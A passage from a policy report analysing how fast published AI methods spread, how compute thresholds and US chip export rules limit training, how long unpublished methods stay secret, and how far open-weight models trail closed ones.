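Take a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, and a group that can afford 10<sup>23</sup>. One eight-chip server could do 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about a year, and would need about a thousand years for 10<sup>26</sup>. The requirement has to fall by a factor of 1,000, so if it falls by a factor *g* each year, the group has to wait

$$
T=\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.
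$$

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a fixed compute budget | Wait with a fixed budget in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 15.3 years | 8.1 years |
| 3× | 6.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 10× | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

The last column also accounts for falling hardware prices, assuming that the group spends the same amount each year and that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. Cheaper chips matter a good deal if algorithms improve slowly, but hardly at all if algorithms improve fast.

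The example assumes that the rate stays constant for years and is the same for small training runs as for large ones. It also assumes that the group gets each new method as soon as it exists and has suitable data and people who can use the method. Any delay in obtaining methods or data lengthens the wait, and a model the group can distill or download shortens it. A government limit on the size of training runs would become less effective at the same rate. By the time the small group catches up with today's model, a developer that still uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can do what would now take 10<sup>29</sup>.

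### Gains that grow with scale

The assumption that small and large runs benefit equally is probably wrong. The 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to individual innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

They began with ablations, experiments in which a researcher removes or reverses one component of a method and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error. They tested the choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), the way the model represents word order, and several other standard components. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than 2×, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from a new basic design, predicts a 21.7× improvement, but a model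 with all of the changes was only 7.9× more efficient than the old baseline. Adding generous estimates from other papers for improvements they did not test brings the total to about 76×, far below 22,000×.

They argue that most of the missing gain comes from methods that help more as training runs get larger. They define the compute-equivalent gain as a function *f*(*C*) of training compute, so that training with the new method on *C*/*f*(*C*) compute matches training with the old method on *C*. All developers benefit equally if *f* is constant, but larger developers benefit more if it rises with *C*.

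To look for such a rise, they compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes. The avoidable part of the error shrank in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM and *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives

$$
f(C)\ \propto\ C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{\,0.28},
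$$

so the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. In the experiments themselves, it grew from 7.9× at a modest level of performance to 29× at a better one. The smaller changes made to Transformers since 2017 showed almost no such growth.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer yields a gain of 352×, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text yields another 3.7×, and everything else yields 2.6×. These gains multiply to about 3,360×, so the researchers measured each share on a logarithmic scale. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to only 20×, less than the 32× that better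 hardware provides over ten years.

A small developer therefore gains less from published methods than the headline rates suggest. The group with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in the example is small only relative to the developer with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It has more compute than the typical notable model of 2023 used, and already gets most of the benefit of a Transformer. But part of the measured progress can't be repeated. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' illustrations, a series of ever larger Transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve compared with an ordinary Transformer. A group that already uses Transformers gains nothing from that 63%, so it may have to wait longer than a historical rate of 3× a year implies. If the next important method also works best at large scale, it will help the larger developer more.

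Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the same results to estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically. If compute had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, and the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. According to Epoch AI's review, the LSTM runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the estimate for recent models extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the slope become very large. If the true difference between the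 two slopes were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485×, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860×, even with the curves held to the measured values at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better tuning might also have narrowed the gap. The claim that large runs gained more is better supported than any of the totals, because the advantage was already growing within the measured range.

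The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and nearly everything else that developers do after pre-training. Forethought expects the gains from these methods to depend on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before a method like GRPO can reinforce that success, but it found no conclusive measurements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also cannot explain the recent rates that MIRI measured. MIRI compared models from 2023 onwards, long after the LSTM had gone out of use, and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability still fell quickly.

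Future methods may not favour large developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their companies kept making runs larger. If compute stopped growing, they might work more on getting the most from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Published research would then help small groups more than it has so far.

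### Progress that comes from data

Better data may explain much of the progress that better algorithms do not, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He points to the shift from raw web pages to text that developers select, clean and increasingly generate for the skills they want. He also sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more, including better optimisers and the success of reinforcement learning, though he attributes that success partly to better starting models.

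Patel and Han tested the idea by combining training methods and data sets from different years. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, moving from 2019 data to 2025 data gained 12×, while moving from 2019 methods to 2025 methods gained 3.7×. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could get most of the benefit of the new data with an old method. Patel and Han judged the models on ten fairly easy tests, mainly multiple-choice questions, and different data might do better on other tests. They also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and that many improvements in method are meant to stop very large runs from failing. An experiment with small models measures little of the benefit of those improvements.

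A rougher comparison supports the same conclusion. The forum post on algorithmic progress compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with nanochat, a small public project that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The writer guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better data by 8, better learning algorithms by 5, and software better fitted to the chips by 2.5. The writer says they have no experience training language models, so the split is only a plausibility check.

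If data matter this much, someone who has only a paper lacks much of the improvement, because papers seldom come with the data. Public data sets partly fill the gap. Everything in Patel and Han's experiment was free to download, including the 2025 collection that produced the 12× gain. But outsiders cannot download the data that leading companies commission from experts or generate with their own models. According to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

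Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, lets outsiders get some of the benefit of training data they don't have. In an early demonstration, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it imitated and took about 3% of the compute. A group can use a strong model as the teacher if it can download an open-weight one or collect enough answers from a commercial one. However, distillation mainly reproduces abilities the teacher already has, so a group that wants a more dangerous ability than any available model offers still needs the compute and data to develop it.

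## Can control of computing power make up for published algorithms?

Training a new model takes compute as well as published methods, so governments might be able to restrict training by controlling the supply of compute, which is scarce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument that compute is easier to govern than algorithms or data because governments can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular users, and because only a few companies make the chips.

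### Why chips are easier to control than methods

Chips are easier to control than published algorithms because they are physical objects. A government can take chips out of use by seizing them, but someone who loses a paper can download it again. Training a frontier model also takes tens of thousands of chips, which are harder to hide because they fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a town.

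Very few companies can make high-end AI chips. According to Barnett, a small number of factories produce virtually all of them, and a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. He doubts that anyone will soon find a simpler way to make the chips, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. New chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because they come from the same few factories.

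Controlling chips could limit AI in roughly the way that controlling plutonium and enriched uranium limits nuclear weapons, but chips are a weaker barrier. Ordinary businesses buy AI chips in enormous numbers, while they have no use for plutonium. Published algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability to about a third of the previous year's level, and no published research does the same for the plutonium needed to make a bomb.

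To be sure that nobody is secretly training a large model, a government would have to find the chips and check how they are used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Inspectors could start by counting the chips and installing cameras at known sites. Timed messages between future chips and servers around the world could verify each chip's location, provided nobody can extract the secret key that identifies it. A data centre's operator could record every job and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a large training run. Most of the methods reviewed need years of further development, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with enough access to the sites could often do without them.

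### What American chip rules restrict

Current controls mainly restrict who can buy or rent chips. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement has covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries since November 2023, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). The department had loosened the policy in January 2026, when it agreed to consider licences for some advanced chips to China case by case. One condition in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers receive for use in the United States.

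A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide this service have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the bureau will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will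 pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement.

"Significant" means 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work as one system are counted together.

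If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 760 H100s could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about a year. Grok 4's training run would take them about half a century. A Chinese company that rents within the limit can therefore do serious research and train a respectable model, but it needs other chips to compete with the largest developers.

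### Evidence from Chinese developers

Chinese AI companies are a good test of whether chips still matter to people who know the methods. They read the same papers as everyone else, and DeepSeek wrote the paper that introduced GRPO.

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, normally leaves about six months between major releases. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion weights in November. One source expected the new rule to delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

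These forecasts were made a week after the rule took effect, so nobody yet knows how long the delays will be. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows licences and smaller rentals. Chips are only part of Z.AI's problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing competitors from training on their models' answers. Moonshot's efforts to get chips are better evidence than its forecast. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) described the company's search for more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to train a successor significantly larger than Kimi K3. Moonshot would hardly need them if published methods could replace chips.

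Better methods can partly make up for having fewer chips, though. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also came close to the leading American systems, although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. Yu also describes allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted abilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware. If the allegations are true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of what a developer can do with published methods and few chips.

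Current evidence suggests that chip limits can delay a skilled developer by months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months. A small group with less expertise and no chips of its own would presumably lose more time, but would also be less likely to attempt a large training run.

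### Training limits have to keep falling

A government can restrict training runs above a certain number of FLOP, whoever carries them out, instead of restricting chips by country. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for extra duties, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can calculate a run's FLOP before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do, and because most small projects fall below them.

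Better algorithms undermine a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. A developer who wants to finish in three months needs about 32,000 chips, again at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, and inspectors can look for buildings large enough to hold them. If better algorithms cut the computation needed threefold a year, about 1,200 chips will be enough after three years, or 32 if they cut it tenfold a year. Inspectors would then have to visit university departments and ordinary companies, nearly all of which would be doing something harmless.

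Lowering the threshold therefore makes control more expensive and more intrusive each year. A threshold set far below today's dangerous level would last longer, but it would restrict many useful models from the start. Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, as the biological design tools in the previous section show.

### Training across many sites

During ordinary training, chips exchange results after almost every step, so developers keep them close together with very fast connections. Distributed training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so developers can spread one training run over several places. Barnett warns that someone could use such methods to train a dangerous model on many clusters, each too small to attract monitoring. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on these methods. Publishing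 it weakens compute control directly, because the methods make chips harder to find as well as more productive.

A group that needs 30,000 chips to train a model in one building needs at least that many for distributed training across thirty buildings, and someone has to make and sell them. This is one of Scher and Thiergart's main reasons for tracking chips from the factory. They suggest that sites with about 5,000 chips each could combine for a large run, so inspectors may need to watch relatively small data centres.

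Scher and Thiergart consider limits on outside connections especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections with one another but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry a model's written answers, which are small, but not the much larger updates that sites would have to exchange to train a model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to read anyone's code, though they would still have to know where the chips are.

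### Smuggled and rented chips

SemiAnalysis, a research company, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips have already reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Together they could repeat Grok 4's training run in two or three weeks. No single Chinese developer has them all, so the total is a poor guide to what Moonshot or Z.AI can train. But it does suggest that export controls have done more to delay the chips and make them more expensive than to keep them out of China.

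Rented chips seem to have mattered too. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. It expects Chinese developers to move more of their training to chips in China and run their finished models abroad.

A limit on training runs depends more on the number of untracked chips than on their share of the world's total. If inspectors know where 95% of ten million chips are, the other half a million are still enough for a frontier run. Barnett adds that smuggled chips lack the sales records that investigators would normally follow, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins. He recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from large data centres instead. A provider can stop a rental in minutes, but a government has to find a sold chip before recovering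 it.

Export rules also restrict customers by nationality, which is a poor predictor of misuse. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It was not designed to stop a criminal group in an unrestricted country from renting a few hundred chips, and it creates obstacles for Chinese companies with harmless plans. A rule aimed at misuse would have to depend on what customers intend to train.

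### Released weights and the low cost of running a model

All these controls apply to training, most of which someone can skip by downloading a model's weights. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. People can therefore share them almost as easily as a published algorithm, and whoever receives them also gets the results of the expensive training.

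The United States no longer tries to control the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have restricted the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally withdraws it. Even if enforced, it would not have stopped anyone from downloading the open-weight models that Chinese companies release. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that these models are becoming more popular abroad.

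Chip controls can still affect people who download models, by slowing the companies that release them. If Moonshot takes twice as long to produce each new model, everyone who uses its weights has to wait longer, including people who would misuse them. The benefit lasts only until another developer releases the weights of an equally capable model.

Once a dangerous model exists, control becomes much harder because running it takes so few chips. Barnett argues that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters, and that preventing the training would be far cheaper. Training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that all of them have been deleted.

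An attacker with one server is still limited, because running thousands of copies of a model, or having it reason for much longer about each problem, takes more chips. Barnett acknowledges that dangerous amounts of such reasoning might be practical only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. But these limits would hardly affect someone who needs the model's help only occasionally, perhaps with a single weapon design.

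### Do compute limits also slow research?

Compute limits would provide more time if they also slowed the discovery of better methods. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips might slow them down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much compute past discoveries had taken.

He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models. For each one, he added up the FLOP in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The two measures differ greatly in some of his examples. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second at full speed.

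| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP in experiments | Speed of chips used (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Divides text into tokens | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of nearly all current language models | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 85 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2,540 |

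A server with eight H100s could repeat every training run in the Transformer paper in about three and a half hours. Developing ZeRO took almost no arithmetic because it only rearranges an existing calculation. Its inventors did not have to train whole models to check it, though they did need many chips at once. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP to develop.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under two kinds of restriction, one on total operations and the other on the hardware a researcher could use. About half would still have been possible with a limit of either about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or eight H100s. He concluded that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that rival countries probably have enough chips for this kind of research despite American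 export controls.

A limit could become more restrictive because research is using more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, both faster than chips became cheaper. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. It will also need 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, if innovations that need almost no arithmetic are excluded. The limit in the November 2026 rule is about 760 H100s, slightly below the projected 1,000, so it might begin to hinder Chinese researchers who depend on rented chips, though not those with enough chips at home.

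The count probably understates how much compute research takes. It includes only experiments in the original papers, so it misses failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. It also leaves out closed companies' unpublished methods, as well as reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, stop unpromising experiments sooner and perhaps look for methods that suit small models. Z.AI's claims about GLM-5.4 fit that expectation.

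The most important omission is probably the tests on larger models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites people in the industry who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at scale. Someone limited to small experiments might therefore spend months on a method that stops working later. They might also underestimate a method like the Transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM grew with the size of the training run. Scher considers a cluster of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable, but the larger tests needed to confirm an idea are easier to notice.

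A small group can therefore invent a method more easily than it can learn whether the method works at frontier scale. But it can sometimes learn this from published research. When Meta and DeepSeek described how they trained their models, every smaller laboratory could learn which ideas had worked in an expensive test without paying for one. Compute limits will slow research much less if the developers who can afford large tests publish the results. Even if they don't, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Scher writes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

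### How much time compute control buys

The delay depends on how many chips a group can use and how fast training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today, twice as much as Grok 4, and a group can use *n* chips for a year without anyone stopping it. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, each chip performs about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in that time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the group can begin a one-year training run after

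$$
T=\frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{10^{27}}{1.26\times10^{22}\,n}\right)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.
$$

| Chips available to the group | 1.57× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 20.4 years | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 760 (the November rule's limit) | 10.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 (a large hidden cluster) | 4.6 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |

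A tenfold increase in the number of chips shortens the wait by 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and by one year if it falls tenfold. Finding hidden chips therefore matters more when methods improve slowly. Slower research would help at least as much. If restrictions reduced the yearly fall in the requirement from tenfold to threefold, a group with 760 chips would wait 4.2 years instead of 2.0.

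These waits assume that authorities find or prevent every larger cluster in every country, which no government can do today. They also assume that the dangerous ability requires a very large training run and that the group keeps the same chips, since faster ones would shorten the wait. Current export rules achieve much less than the table suggests, because they apply only to some countries and came after many chips had been sold. The Moonshot forecast implies a delay of about six months per major release for a company that would keep its chips at home.

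The group's wait ends early if a developer with enough chips trains the model first and releases the weights or has them stolen. The wait would be longer if developers could keep their new methods secret.

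## How long do unpublished AI methods stay secret?

An algorithmic secret is a new method that a developer uses but doesn't publish. Competitors need more compute to match the developer's results until they learn the method or find a substitute. The diffusion lag is the time between one developer's first use of a method and its availability to others. Outsiders cannot measure this lag while the method is secret, so most of the evidence comes from methods that later became known. In the best-documented case, a competitor published what seems to be an equivalent method about four months after the release of the first product that used the original.

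### How a withheld method spreads

Staff who change employers take their knowledge with them. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, and the companies most eager to hire them are direct competitors. If 40 people understand a method and each has a 5% chance of joining a competitor within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. Trade-secret law forbids departing staff to take files, but a former employer will struggle to prove that someone used an idea they remembered. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce contracts that ban people from working for a competitor. A company can reduce this risk by telling fewer people about the method, but researchers who cannot discuss each other's work will probably progress more slowly.

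Products and papers also give hints about unpublished methods. Customers can see how well a model performs, how long it takes to answer and what it costs, and an experienced researcher can sometimes guess from this what has changed. An announcement alone can be enough to make others start searching. For example, Google announced quantum circuits but withheld them, and others have rediscovered them. Companies can do little to hide such hints, because they have to show customers what their products can do.

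Theft is easier to resist, at least when the thief is a criminal or a small competitor. Scher doubts that corporate security can stop a well-resourced government. But a government that steals a method may guard it as carefully as the company did, in which case only one more group would have it.

A competitor can also train its own model on the answers of a developer's model. This practice, called distillation, copies some of the model's abilities without revealing how the developer produced them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for action against Chinese AI, and "much" is imprecise, but distillation does happen. A company can limit it by hiding its model's reasoning and closing the accounts of customers who collect answers in bulk.

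Independent discovery is the channel that secrecy can do least about. Suppose *N* competitors are looking for a method, each would take an average time *τ* to find it, and a fraction *q* of them publish what they find. If they search independently, with a constant chance of success, the average waits are

$$
T_{\text{first rediscovery}}=\frac{\tau}{N},\qquad T_{\text{first publication}}=\frac{\tau}{qN}.
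$$

If six competitors would each take two years on average to rediscover a method, the first will do so after four months on average. If only two of the six would publish it, the method becomes public after a year on average. A method can therefore stay secret from the public much longer than from leading companies, and how long depends heavily on whether the companies that rediscover it also keep it secret. Real competitors follow similar leads, so they are likely to succeed or fail together more often than in this model.

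### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

The main idea of GRPO is to compare each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same question. Someone can remember that sentence and repeat it in conversation without leaving a trace, so limits on network traffic can't keep it secret. Such limits can slow the theft of model weights, which are far too large to memorize. At 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 22 hours to send a terabyte of weights over the internet. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the transfer would take about three months.

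The places where researchers talk are also easier to break into than the systems that hold their companies' models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work early the previous year and taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models.

The exact settings, working code and collection of graded problems are easier to protect than a method's basic idea. They may fill many files, which a company can guard much as it guards model weights. A competitor who knows only the idea must recreate the rest by experiment. Scher concludes that securing algorithms and data would delay other groups at first, but that nobody could be sure those groups had made no progress since. They could still learn from open research, which Scher suggests may be several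 months behind the frontier.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI withheld the training method, but DeepSeek later published the method it used to train its own reasoning model, R1.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek's researchers publish GRPO |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and withholds its training method |
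| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts an early reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, online |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3, whose base version it uses for R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1's weights and a paper describing its training |

OpenAI had disclosed part of its method. It announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but customers using the product saw only summaries. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full reasoning. Competitors therefore knew what kind of training to try and that it was worth a large investment, but they didn't know the details of how to do it.

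DeepSeek's recipe turned out to be simple, applying GRPO to a strong base model and grading the answers with fixed rules. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model to reach its score. That count starts on the day OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI's secret was unusually valuable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. If such a valuable secret gave OpenAI only a few months before a competitor had something similar, less valuable ones may not last much longer, although competitors will put less effort into finding them.

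R1 shows that a skilled laboratory with a strong base model could reach test scores similar to o1's without OpenAI's instructions. We can't tell whether DeepSeek rediscovered OpenAI's method, because OpenAI has never published it. It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's work came after o1. DeepSeek had GRPO seven months before o1 and may already have been trying it on longer reasoning. If so, 130 days underestimates how long rediscovery takes.

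The role of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is also disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from those models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model probably included text they had written. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from the product, though ordinary answers might still have improved the base model.

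Similar test scores may also overstate how far DeepSeek had caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open-weight models of 2026 can do many of the tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is too sweeping, but a model can match another on mathematics tests and still be much less useful.

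### Later cases

In a second case, OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs for five of the six problems. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Neither published a full training method. On 27 November, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward another for writing proofs. It also rewarded the second model for finding faults in its own work.

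The near match with R1's 130 days is a coincidence, but the case still adds some evidence, because OpenAI had announced a result without releasing the model, so competitors could not train on its answers. But the problems had been public for four months when DeepSeek released its model, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they used similar methods.

The newsletter Interconnects describes a newer training method that had spread across leading AI models by 2026. Developers train several specialist models, for example one for mathematics and one for programming, and then combine their abilities in a single model, which writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' judgements of them. Interconnects associates the method with MiMo Flash V2, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The method spread partly through published reports, so it is better evidence of how quickly published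 methods spread than of how long unpublished ones stay secret.

These cases are a biased sample because we can see when a competitor rediscovers a method and publishes it, but a secret that holds for five years leaves no public record. Mertens and colleagues found that about half of the major developers' efficiency gains are specific to particular companies, which suggests that some advantages do stay private, although private data could account for part of those gains.

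### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Several groups measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. When a model's weights become public, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. No open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

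Other estimates are longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. For cyber security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, finds that the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that Moonshot's model performed about as well on three new ranges as an Anthropic model from June.

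| Estimate | Date | Open-weight model | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Several fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Leading models | Cyber attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese models | General | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
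| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | About 5 months |

The last figure is the time from the closed model's appearance in June to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The open-weight model was therefore about two months behind on a general index and five months behind on simulated attacks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored less than half the top American models' average of 76.2% in a British and American test of cyberattack ability.

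The choice of tests also affects the general figures. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was written. Once every good model passes a test, it no longer shows which model is ahead.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show how long a secret lasts. Let *L* be the life of a secret, from its developer's first use of the method until the method becomes public, and let *G* be the gap between the closed model's release and an open-weight model that matches it. Then

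$$
L = G + (t_{\text{release}}-t_{\text{first use}}) + (t_{\text{public}}-t_{\text{match}}).
$$

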